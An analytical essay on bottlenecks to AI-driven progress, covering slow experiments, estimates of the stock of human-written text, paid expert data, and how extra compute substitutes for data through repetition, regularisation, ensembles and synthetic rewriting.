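Whether data arrive slowly is a separate question from whether they can be gathered in parallel, though people often conflate the two. A thousand independent experiments that each take a week would occupy one laboratory for about 19 years, but a thousand laboratories could finish them in a week. But if each experiment depends on the result of the one before, ten of them take ten weeks however many laboratories are available.

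If an experiment takes time L, m laboratories produce m/L results per unit of time. A chain of k dependent experiments takes time kL, regardless of m.

Laboratories can sometimes shorten a chain of experiments by running more of them at once. Suppose each of the ten experiments has a yes-or-no result that determines which one comes next. A laboratory could run every experiment that might be needed in the first week, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023. But this requires knowing every possible next step in advance. It fails if a later experiment uses cells that an earlier one has to grow, or an idea that only a surprising result would suggest.

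Some experiments are fast but hard to run in parallel. A particle collision is over almost instantly, but the world has few large accelerators, so physicists can't get more data simply by running many of them at once.

Extra laboratories require money, equipment and staff, and compute alone supplies none of these. Experimental data can therefore have a low compute elasticity even when a rich company could gather a lot of it quickly.

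Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, treats slow experiments and parallel work separately. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He asks what would then limit progress, just as a shortage of planes limits an air force that has plenty of pilots. He lists the speed of the outside world, missing data, unpredictable systems, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics.

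Amodei guesses that such AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal rate. Even 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years might be possible, but Amodei is very sceptical of 100 years in a single year. Both would be at least a hundred times the normal rate, but slow experiments make the second less plausible. In ten years, laboratories can run many projects side by side and still have time for several rounds of each, whereas in one year almost everything would have to work the first time.

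The tenfold guess is right only if intelligence is scarcer in biology than laboratory time. Amodei notes that a few researchers make most of the major discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and that many discoveries could have come earlier. For example, scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Amodei thinks most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

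This is reasonable evidence that good ideas are scarce, but the examples are all discoveries that people eventually made. They wouldn't include ideas that failed because the experiments took too long or cost too much. Waiting could therefore take up a larger share of the time in biology than the famous cases suggest.

### Getting by with fewer experiments

The waiting-time formula assumes that AI needs the same series of experiments as people do. Amodei suggests that AI could choose better ones and learn more from each round. If it needs only a fraction r of the original cycles, the speed-up becomes:

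1/(r × ((1 − p) + p/s))

If 80 per cent of the time goes to thinking and 20 per cent to waiting, halving the number of cycles raises the maximum speed-up from fivefold to tenfold. To reach a hundredfold speed-up, AI would have to skip at least 95 per cent of the cycles. Nobody knows what share of cycles AI can skip, and this may be the main uncertainty in the argument about waiting.

AI could also draw more from data that already exist. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to find many connections between scientific fields whose researchers rarely talk to one another. Finding such a connection requires no new experiment, although confirming it usually does.

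A third possibility is to calculate the answer from known physical laws. The basic laws are compact and accurate, so in principle a powerful enough computer could replace many experiments. But the laws describe how a system changes from a given starting point, and someone still has to measure that starting point, such as which molecules are in a particular cell. Simulating a whole human body atom by atom is also far out of reach.

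In chaotic systems, small errors in measuring the starting conditions grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring those conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about ten days. Amodei therefore expects even very powerful AI to predict such systems only slightly further ahead than people can with today's computers.

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011), the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel make a more general case against the experiment objection. They concede that parallel work may not speed up some experiments, just as nine women can't have a baby in one month. But they argue that how long a seemingly slow experiment takes may depend on the experimenter's skill. For example, instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, an AI might get the same information from a set of clever micro-experiments.

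They also argue that research companies complain about a shortage of scientists, not about slow natural processes. If more scientists would find faster ways to experiment, present methods can't be at the physical limit. It would be an implausible coincidence if the shortage of scientists and the speed of natural processes both limited research at the same moment.

This shows that experiments can probably get faster, but not by how much. Waiting could become a serious limit later without any coincidence. In the example where thinking takes 80 per cent of the time, a company would be right to say that its main problem was a lack of scientists, but waiting would still limit the speed-up to fivefold if its experiments got no faster. Loosemore and Goertzel define an explosion as a hundredfold to thousandfold increase in intelligence. Their picture of a thousand years of science in one year assumes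 that experiment speed doesn't become a significant limit within that range.

### Faster progress where answers are easy to check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a more moderate view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They object to the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, and also to treating existing institutions as fixed. For example, if clinical trials slow down new medicines, they want to know how to make testing faster, perhaps by doing some of it on computers.

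They count predictions of a century's progress in a few years among the views that often ignore such obstacles. This is a little unfair to Amodei's essay, much of which is about these obstacles. The disagreement is mostly about how quickly AI could get around them.

Kapoor and colleagues also differ from Reed, who thinks that slow adoption deprives AI of data and so holds back its abilities. They think abilities can improve rapidly while hospitals and companies take much longer to use them. Both effects could occur together, but only Reed's would make data a limit on AI's abilities.

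They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked answers and its abilities on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, so this result could soon be out of date.

The time it takes to check work is one plausible reason for the gap. A computer can check a million short programs overnight. If an expert needs two hours to judge a research paper, judging a million papers takes two million hours, or about a thousand people working full time for a year. Training by trial and error is therefore much easier on programs than on papers. Other possible causes include models losing track of long projects.

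Lambert expects a similar split within AI research. Training speed and the cost of an answer are easy to measure, and AI agents should improve both quickly. Lambert thinks AI could automate research on the design and training data of current kinds of models within two or three years. That would be a large part of the work, but Lambert doesn't expect it to make the models very different in nature.

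## Human-made text, images and video: how much exists and how fast it grows

People have written a very large but limited amount of text, and they add to it at their own pace. The best-known attempt to measure it comes from Epoch AI, the research group whose forecast Fortune reported. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much public human text exists and when a single training run would use all of it. The figures below come from the heavily revised 2024 version.

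### Counting the text on the web

The first of their two methods starts by estimating how many web pages are in Google's search index. Google doesn't publish that number, but it does report roughly how many pages contain a given word. If a word appears on one page in a hundred and Google finds it on 2.5 billion pages, the index has about 250 billion pages. The group did this for 100 words and got a median estimate of 250 billion pages, with a 95 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

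For the amount of text on a page, they used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages run by a non-profit organisation. Its average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The published median is a little higher, at 510 trillion, because it comes from a simulation over the whole range of each input. The 95 per cent interval is 130 to 2,100 trillion.

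The second method is based on how much internet users write. Using statistics from large online platforms, the group estimated that users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. The group assumed that the average user writes the same amount every year, scaled the figure by the number of internet users in each year, and added up the years to get 3,100 trillion tokens. This total includes text that search engines can't reach, so the group treats it as an upper bound for the first method's estimate.

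Much of this text is too poor to train on. After looking at experiments in which stricter filtering improved models, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that between 10 and 40 per cent of web text is usable once duplicates are gone. They then adjusted upwards, by a factor of up to five, because a developer can train on the same text several times. For example, if a fifth of the text is usable and repetition is worth a factor of three, the stock is:

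510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 306 trillion tokens

The group's own estimate is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. This is not the amount of distinct text, which in the example is only about 100 trillion tokens.

Books would add relatively little text. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library that contain 242 billion tokens, or about 246,000 per volume. Matching 100 trillion tokens of web text would take about 400 million such books. Text that anyone may freely use is also fairly scarce. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, which is about 2 trillion tokens at four bytes each.

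### When one training run would use it all

To project demand, Villalobos and colleagues averaged two forecasts. One continues the past trend, in which the training sets of language models grew 2.4-fold a year. The other starts from expected compute. If a developer uses 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla did, then N = D/20, and C = 6ND becomes:

D = √(20C/6)

In the combined forecast, training datasets reach the size of the available stock in 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032. By then the stock would have grown to about 400 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 operations. Developers who train small models on extra data, with five times as many tokens per parameter, would reach the limit about a year earlier.

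According to the paper, text written by models, other kinds of data and more efficient learning will probably make up for the shortage, so progress should continue past that point.

The 2022 version predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. In *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper of the same title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) explain why the date changed. They originally assumed that good training text was about half web pages and half carefully chosen sources such as books and scientific papers, which gave a stock of only 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that well-filtered web text could train models better than the chosen sources, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can learn from repeated text multiplied it by another two to five.

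The first forecast predicted demand for training text roughly correctly, but it misjudged which text is usable. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, more than the forecast's estimate of the total stock of good text. The current estimate could be wrong for the same reason.

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the world had reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* objects to the phrase. The phrase's comparison with peak oil is a little misleading, since training on a text doesn't use it up and people keep writing more. But Sutskever's remark fits the growth rates, because training sets more than double every year and human writing doesn't grow that fast.

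### How fast text, training sets and compute grow

Nobody has measured the growth of the web directly. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because old pages disappear or Google drops the least useful ones. The number of internet users grows by 2 to 4 per cent a year, and the number of tweets per user has hardly changed. Villalobos and colleagues therefore estimated that the web grows by 0 to 10 per cent a year.

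Common Crawl appears to grow faster. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), the archive holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month, or 12 to 20 per cent a year. But the crawler often returns to the same page. When the archive had 250 billion pages, Villalobos and colleagues counted only 75 billion different addresses. New pages also increasingly contain model-written text.

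Epoch AI tracks the other quantities in the table, apart from the lower figure for training sets, which comes from Villalobos and colleagues.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Public human text | 0 to 10% | 7 years or more |
| Training sets of language models | 2.4× to 3.7× | 6 to 10 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
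| Compute for the largest language-model training runs, since 2020 | 5× | 5 months |

Even if compute caused all of the growth in text, the elasticity would be ln 1.1/ln 5, or about 0.06. The true value is probably closer to zero, since people would have written nearly all of this text anyway.

The growth rates also show how long a given stock would last. If S is the stock, D the current training set, and g_S and g_D their annual growth factors, the time left in years is:

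t = ln(S/D)/ln(g_D/g_S)

The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in April 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. If training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year from that size and the stock of human-made text grew by 5 per cent a year, developers would use up the stock in mid-2026 if it started at 100 trillion tokens, in late 2027 if it started at 300 trillion, and in the spring of 2029 if it started at 1,000 trillion. A tenfold uncertainty about the stock therefore changes the date by less than three years.

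Training sets may not have kept growing, though. In Epoch AI's list of published sizes, which runs to August 2025, they grew 2.4-fold in the year from Llama 3 to Qwen3, in line with the trend. Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 followed with smaller sets of 16 trillion and 23 trillion tokens. In 2026, the K2-Horizon models used 22 trillion, almost half of them synthetic.

One explanation is that developers have run short of good text. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two others for an earlier pause in the growth of pretraining: AI companies didn't have enough chips, and they had found more efficient ways to turn compute into better performance. Published sizes alone can't show which explanation is right, especially since they come mostly from companies that publish their models' weights.

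### What developers don't disclose

For many leading models, outsiders can only estimate how much text went into training. Epoch AI lists 4.9 trillion tokens for GPT-4, while Our World in Data gives almost 13 trillion. Training datasets usually take about a year to grow by that factor. Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released the same day. The larger number was probably estimated from compute, so it is weak evidence that anyone has trained on that much text.

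The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. If all of that compute had gone to pretraining with 20 tokens per parameter, the run would have needed about 41 trillion tokens, roughly a seventh of the estimated stock.

Published totals may count the same text several times, and they rarely show how much of the text a model wrote. OpenAI told Nature in 2024 that it used public data, private data from partners, synthetic data and data from paid trainers. It gave no amounts and had not disclosed the size of the training set for o1, its newest model at the time.

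### Images, audio and video

Images and video take up far more storage than text, but how much a language model can learn from them is uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues converted them into an equivalent number of text tokens. Estimates of the information in one image ranged from three tokens to several hundred, so they chose 30. People take roughly one to two trillion pictures a year, so at 30 tokens each, ten years of pictures come to a few hundred trillion tokens. At three tokens each, the total would be a tenth as large.

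The paper assumes that each second of video is worth as much as one image. Users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or almost a trillion seconds a year. The paper estimates that ten years of YouTube contain 100 trillion tokens and that all the video on the web contains 1,350 trillion. Its assumptions give about three times as much, or 4,000 trillion for the whole web. At past growth rates, this correction would delay a data shortage by little more than a year, even if all the video were useful.

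The paper suggests that most of the useful information in videos could be in the spoken words. Even if people talked at 130 words a minute throughout those ten years of YouTube videos, the transcripts would contain about 26 trillion tokens, fewer than Alibaba used to train Qwen3.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful about images. He calculated, according to Nature, that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from 10 trillion tokens. This compares volumes of data, and much of what a child sees is nearly the same from one moment to the next. Still, children learn things about objects and movement that few people write down, so video could help fill gaps in coverage even if it adds little to the effective quantity of text.

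Video is also easier to expand. Manufacturers made about 7 billion camera sensors in 2020. If all of them recorded for a year, they would produce roughly a thousand times as much video as the web held when Villalobos and colleagues wrote. More compute wouldn't produce more footage, but it would let developers use footage that is now too expensive to train on, so the elasticity of usable video could be somewhat above zero for a while.

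### Private text and blocked crawlers

People also write a great deal that search engines don't index. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold around 1,000 trillion tokens, and messaging apps about as much. The estimate for closed platforms is very rough, since scaling up from Facebook's share of web traffic gives 3,000 trillion, while scaling up from Reddit's gives 140 trillion.

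Even if a developer could use all of this, it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. No developer is likely to get all of it, because competing companies hold the data and users wrote their messages without expecting anyone to train on them. The quality is also probably low. Companies can sometimes train on data they already hold. According to Nature, Meta trained AI on sound and images from its virtual-reality headsets, but Zoom's terms ruled out training on customers' calls.

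Some public text is becoming harder to get. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away, in a small file that crawlers are supposed to read or in the site's terms of use. Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits training data, studied the best and most-used sources in three large web datasets. According to Nature, restrictions covered less than 3 per cent of the tokens from these sources in 2023 and 20 to 33 per cent in 2024.

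These figures are more than two years old. Restrictions also don't remove copies that developers already have, and some crawlers don't obey them. By the formula above, losing a third of the whole stock would bring the date forward by only about six months. The loss of quality might matter more, because Longpre's group studied the sources developers most wanted. News sites also supply much of the text about recent events, which older copies can't replace.

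Some owners of text want payment. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and eight other newspapers did the same in April 2024. Payment could make more text available to rich companies, but Longpre expects academic researchers to suffer most.

### Buying new data from experts

Developers can also pay people to produce the data they lack. Mercor, one of the largest companies in this business, recruits professionals for AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a former journalist who joined a Mercor project. Several hundred people on the project wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what makes an answer good. Each task took hours, and other workers checked the results.

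The pay varies widely. The journalist first saw a copywriting job advertised at $45 an hour, while PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offered civil rights attorneys $400.

Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91 per cent came from developers of large AI models, and about two-thirds, or $409 million, went to the contractors. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would pay for about 4.1 million hours of work. If the contractors typed 40 words a minute without pausing, they would produce roughly 12 billion tokens in that time, while Alibaba used 3,000 times as many for Qwen3.

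Writing Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens at that speed and price would cost $1.2 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues considered a cheaper version, in which 10 million people typing eight hours a day, every day for a year, would write about 70 trillion words for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Paying people to write is therefore a poor way to make up for a shortage of text. Developers buy expert work for its quality, or because it covers skills that the web doesn't.

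AI companies still spend much less on outside data than on compute. Transformer puts the amounts at billions of dollars a year for data and tens of billions for compute. Mercor's income from all AI developers was about $560 million in the first half of 2026. Anthropic alone spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). By the end of September the figure had reached $18.8 billion, which Sacra compares with $4.4 billion a year earlier. Comparing Mercor's income with Anthropic's spending understates what companies spend on data, because Mercor has several large competitors and developers also make data themselves. Anthropic's figure also includes the cost of running its models for customers.

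Money can bring in more experts up to a point. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company has a network of more than five million experts, but according to 凤凰网, only about 30,000 work on the platform in a typical week. For ordinary writing, the number of willing people doesn't seem to be the limit. One project paused two days after a journalist started working on it, and a supervisor later announced its cancellation, although the journalist still wanted the work.

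Higher pay may not quickly increase the supply of people with rare skills. Peter McIntyre's company builds environments for training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text that the model reads. The company needs people who are very good at such attacks, and McIntyre told Transformer there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". A higher fee might draw one away from another AI company, but training a new one could take years. McIntyre also warned that rushing the work produces "slop".

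The supply of expert data is the number of experts times the hours they work times what they produce in an hour. Compute can increase only their hourly output. An expert may be able to correct a model's draft faster than write a new one, and a good list of criteria can help score any number of attempts in a training environment. Expert data might therefore have an elasticity above zero, although nobody seems to have measured how much more an expert produces with this help.

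### What would show how close the limit is

Developers could provide the most useful evidence by publishing how many distinct tokens they train on, how often they repeat them and how many are model-generated. Outsiders could then tell whether the largest companies have used a tenth of the good text or nearly all of it.

Researchers with enough compute could also test the usable share of the web, perhaps the weakest number in the estimate. They could train same-sized models on text that current filters keep and on text that they reject, then measure how many rejected tokens it takes to match one kept token. The web holds about 200 trillion distinct usable tokens if the usable share is 40 per cent, but about 50 trillion if it is 10 per cent, which is not much more than Alibaba used in 2025. A new audit of crawler restrictions would show how much of that text developers can still collect.

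Spending is a more indirect test of whether data is running short. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that AI companies spent far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. It has not so far, which suggests that more compute is still worth buying. But web text costs almost nothing to copy, and money cannot increase the amount people wrote in the past, so a developer could run short of it without spending much more on data.

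## What extra computing power buys when the text is fixed

A developer that can't get more text can still spend more compute on the text it has. It can train on the same text repeatedly, change the training method so that the model learns more from each token, or have a model rewrite the text and train on the result. These methods make a fixed corpus act like a larger one, but only up to a point.

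### The value of repeated tokens

An epoch is one pass through the training text. Most early developers of large language models trained for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against any repetition. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) tested this advice with more than 400 training runs. The models had between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, and some trained for up to 1,500 epochs.

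Training on the same text a few times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Both runs used the same amount of compute.

To describe what happens after more passes, the group replaced D in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of data, D′:

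D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. R* sets how quickly repeats lose value, and the group's fit gives about 15. Under this formula, text loses roughly a fifteenth of its remaining value each time the model trains on it again, so the total value of all the passes levels off.

For four passes, R is 3 and D′ is U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−0.2))), or 3.7 times U, so four passes are worth almost as much as four times the text. Forty passes are worth only 14.9 times the text, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times. The fourth pass adds about 85 per cent as much as the same amount of new text would, and the fortieth adds about 8 per cent.

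If the model stays the same size, the number of passes over the text grows in proportion to compute. At first, 1% more compute therefore adds about 1% to the effective data. The gain is still 0.88% at four passes but only 0.2% at forty.

### When repetition makes a model worse

In this formula, another pass over the text never makes the model worse. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often overfits. It memorises details that don't help it predict new text, and its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues knew that their formula underestimated the loss in such runs, for example after 44 passes.

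Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens as if they were new and then add a separate penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of their law is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The last term grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per distinct token. The group fitted the new formula to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 passes. With P at 0.023, it accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in loss among the runs with repeated text. The older formula, refitted to the same runs, accounted for 58 per cent.

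A common remedy for overfitting is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly towards zero at every training step. A pattern that appears in many passages keeps pushing the relevant parameters away from zero, but a detail from a single passage is reinforced less often and tends to fade. When Lovelace's group raised weight decay to ten times its usual strength, P fell to 0.0071, a drop of about 70 per cent.

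The earlier example of a trillion parameters and 15 trillion distinct tokens shows how much the choice of formula matters. The table gives the data penalty plus any overfitting penalty, in nats:

| Passes | Discounted repeats | Overfitting penalty, usual weight decay | Overfitting penalty, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
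| 40 | 0.012 | 0.068 | 0.027 |

With an overfitting penalty, the best number of passes is about four at the usual weight decay and about ten at the strong setting. Forty passes at the usual setting would leave the model much worse than one pass, because more data can lower this model's loss by only about 0.03, and even a small overfitting penalty outweighs that gain.

The table combines constants from different studies, and its model is about a thousand times as large as the largest in Lovelace's fit. It also doesn't account for strong weight decay making models worse at every compute budget when they read the text only once. With 250 million distinct tokens, strong weight decay was better above roughly 3 × 10^18 operations.

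For using extra compute, Muennighoff and colleagues recommended smaller models and more passes over the text, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer passes. Lovelace's group traced the difference to the older study's Chinchilla constants, which came from Hoffmann's runs and fitted Muennighoff's own single-pass runs poorly. With refitted constants, the older formula also favoured larger models.

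They then tested the advice with 500 million distinct tokens and a budget of 2 × 10^19 operations. Following the older formula, they trained a model with 950 million parameters for seven passes over the data and got a loss of 2.96. They got a lower loss, 2.88, by using their own law, which gave a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes.

### Why studies disagree about larger models

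Chai and Xiong (2026) show in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that whether repeating text harms large models more or less than small ones depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Earlier researchers had found both results. When models of different sizes trained on the same billion tokens of web text, the best number of passes over the text fell from 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When larger models were given proportionally more text, the best number stayed at about 4.

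They also measured what repeated tokens are worth by comparing each run with others that used only new text. A second pass was worth 87 to 102 per cent as much as new text. The value then fell, and they define a critical number of passes, R_c, at which repeated tokens are on average worth half as much as new ones:

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

Here, D includes repeated text. R_c is about five at 20 training tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. If each repeat is worth half as much as new text, five passes over a text are worth one pass over three times as much new text, and ten passes are worth one pass over 5.5 times as much. These runs used no weight decay, so a better training method might raise both figures.

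Models also did much worse when they saw each block of text several times in a row than when they went through the whole corpus before starting again. Code could be repeated fewer times than prose before results suffered, probably because it is more predictable and leaves less to learn on later passes. Splitting the same words into different tokens on each pass helped at eight or sixteen passes but hurt at four or fewer.

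### Getting more from each token

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. They first tuned the standard method by varying the model size and the number of passes over the text. The loss got no lower than about 3.75, because larger models and extra passes eventually led to overfitting.

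Much stronger weight decay, up to 30 times the usual setting, changed this. Larger models now kept improving up to 1.4 billion parameters, the largest size tested. With N in billions, the losses followed this curve:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

An infinitely large model would therefore reach 3.43, if the curve holds that far.

Combining several models worked even better. To build an ensemble, a developer trains separate models on the same text, each with different random starting values and a different document order, and averages their predictions. The models make somewhat different mistakes, which partly cancel out. One theory is that each model learns only some of the useful patterns, so a group learns more of them.

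An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The group estimates a limit of 3.17 if both the number of models and their size grow without bound.

The group calculated how much text the standard method would need to reach the same loss. To match the extrapolated limits, it would need 2.29 times as much text for strong weight decay alone and 5.17 times as much for strong weight decay with ensembles. To match the best models the group trained, it would need 2.09 times as much for a single network and 3.75 times as much for an ensemble of five. The standard method already repeats the text, so these gains come on top of the gain from repetition.

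An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computing power to run as one model. Distillation can avoid most of this extra computation. The ensemble writes a large amount of text, and a new model, the student, trains on a mixture of this text and the original. In the experiment, the ensemble had a loss of 3.32, and the best single model of the student's size had a loss of 3.57. The student reached 3.36, keeping 83 per cent of the improvement.

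The group also tried the method on a 3-billion-parameter model that others had already trained on different text. An ensemble of eight such models, given 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests. One model trained on 73 billion tokens with the original settings scored 39.2. Part of this more than 17-fold reduction in text came from correcting the original settings, which were poor. Smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5.

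Weak baselines have made other methods look better than they are. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage, seemed to learn more from repeated text than ordinary models, which only predict the next word. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) began by reproducing this result, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, and the diffusion model's advantage largely disappeared.

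Xu's group trained ordinary models on each passage twice, once complete and once with random tokens hidden, which makes it harder to rely on memorised wording. This still helped a little when added to strong weight decay, about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

The training method may also affect whether a model can be too large for its text, even with unlimited compute. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) fits a scaling law to several kinds of networks. Under that law, every fixed dataset has a model size beyond which the best achievable loss gets worse. Kim and colleagues found no such point up to 1.4 billion parameters. The results are compatible because Bryant and Liu's law assumes a fixed training method, while Kim's group chose a new weight decay for each model size.

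### When compute, data or the model is the limit

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) distinguishes three situations for a developer with a given model and corpus. A run is compute-bound if more passes over the corpus, or more rewritten text, would still lower the loss. It is data-bound if only new text would help. It is model-bound if even new text would not help and the developer needs a larger model.

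To find the boundaries, they trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion new tokens, plus as many as 120 billion repeated or rewritten ones. Their formula has the same shape as Muennighoff's, but R* is no longer a constant. For repetition, they fit:

R* = K × (D/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41)

Here ln K is 10.93, and D counts only new tokens. For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion new tokens, R* is about 4, so repeating the corpus can help at most as much as having five times as many new tokens. About ten passes give 90 per cent of that gain. The run is mostly compute-bound until then and nearly data-bound afterwards.

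The maximum benefit of repeating text falls as models grow. If the formula still held for a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, R* would be 0.2, and unlimited repetition would make the text only as useful as 1.2 times as much unrepeated text. The older formula gives 16 times for the same case.

Neither figure is reliable at that scale. When Qin and colleagues fitted their law to their two smallest model sizes and predicted the larger ones, the typical error was about 8 per cent of the loss. The whole avoidable loss in the trillion-parameter example is only about 3 per cent. Chai and Xiong also found that the critical number of passes hardly depends on model size. They found that repeats gain value as the number of tokens per parameter rises, whereas Qin and colleagues found that repeats lose value.

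Chai and Xiong attribute the second disagreement to method, since inferring the value of a repeat from a fitted curve magnifies small errors in the curve. They add that a formula like Qin's can't describe a run that ends worse than a single pass, which happened in about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check. Their direct measurements seem more trustworthy, though these too come from small models.

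### Having a model rewrite the text

A developer can have another model rephrase a document instead of repeating the same text in training. The facts stay roughly the same, but the wording changes, so memorising exact sentences is less useful.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) returned to their 200 million tokens and had Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article. Training a 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of original and rewritten text lowered its loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, an improvement that would otherwise have required about 1.48 times as much original text. The gain had nearly levelled off by 32 rewrites per document.

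Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc", with the original at the end, raised the gain to 1.64 times. Predicting the original from the shorter rewrites may teach a model more, because it has to fill in details that the rewrites left out. The best method, with a gain of 1.80 times, split each original into pieces and inserted model-written explanations of how each piece leads to the next.

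Qin and colleagues compared rewriting with plain repetition, using a smaller model to write the new versions. At 20 new tokens per parameter, rewriting was clearly better for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition clearly better above about 190 million. This is consistent with the megadoc results, because the 300-million-parameter model there had less than one original token per parameter, and rewriting is also better in Qin's fit when text is that scarce. The fit suggests, however, that rewriting would do almost nothing for models above 7 billion parameters with plenty of text.

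Larger gains in other studies are often gains in something else, such as training speed. Qin's group cites experiments by Kang and colleagues in which a mixture with about 30 per cent rephrased text made training 5 to 10 times as fast. A developer with plenty of text but little compute would value that highly, but it doesn't show how much more a model can learn from a fixed corpus.

The proportions of the mixture also matter. Kim and colleagues had to tune the share of rewritten text and the number of passes over the original separately. They wouldn't expect steady improvement from pooling all the text, because each new batch of rewrites would also change how often the model sees the original.

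Compute can also be used to filter text. Muennighoff and colleagues scored web documents with a language model and kept the quarter that the model predicted best, about 44 billion tokens. Training on this text for almost two passes gave better results on language tasks than training on the same total number of unfiltered tokens for one pass. Removing documents with overlapping passages, which left 21 billion tokens for four passes, did not help. Filtering can therefore improve results even though it leaves less text, but only if it removes the right text.

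### Model collapse

Training on model-written text can also make a model worse. Suppose a 1,000-word text contains a rare word once. A model that learned the word frequencies perfectly would use that word, on average, once in every 1,000 words. But 37 per cent of the 1,000-word texts it wrote would lack the word, and a model trained only on one of those would never use it. If each model trains only on 1,000 words written by the one before, about 84 per cent of such rare words will have disappeared after ten rounds.

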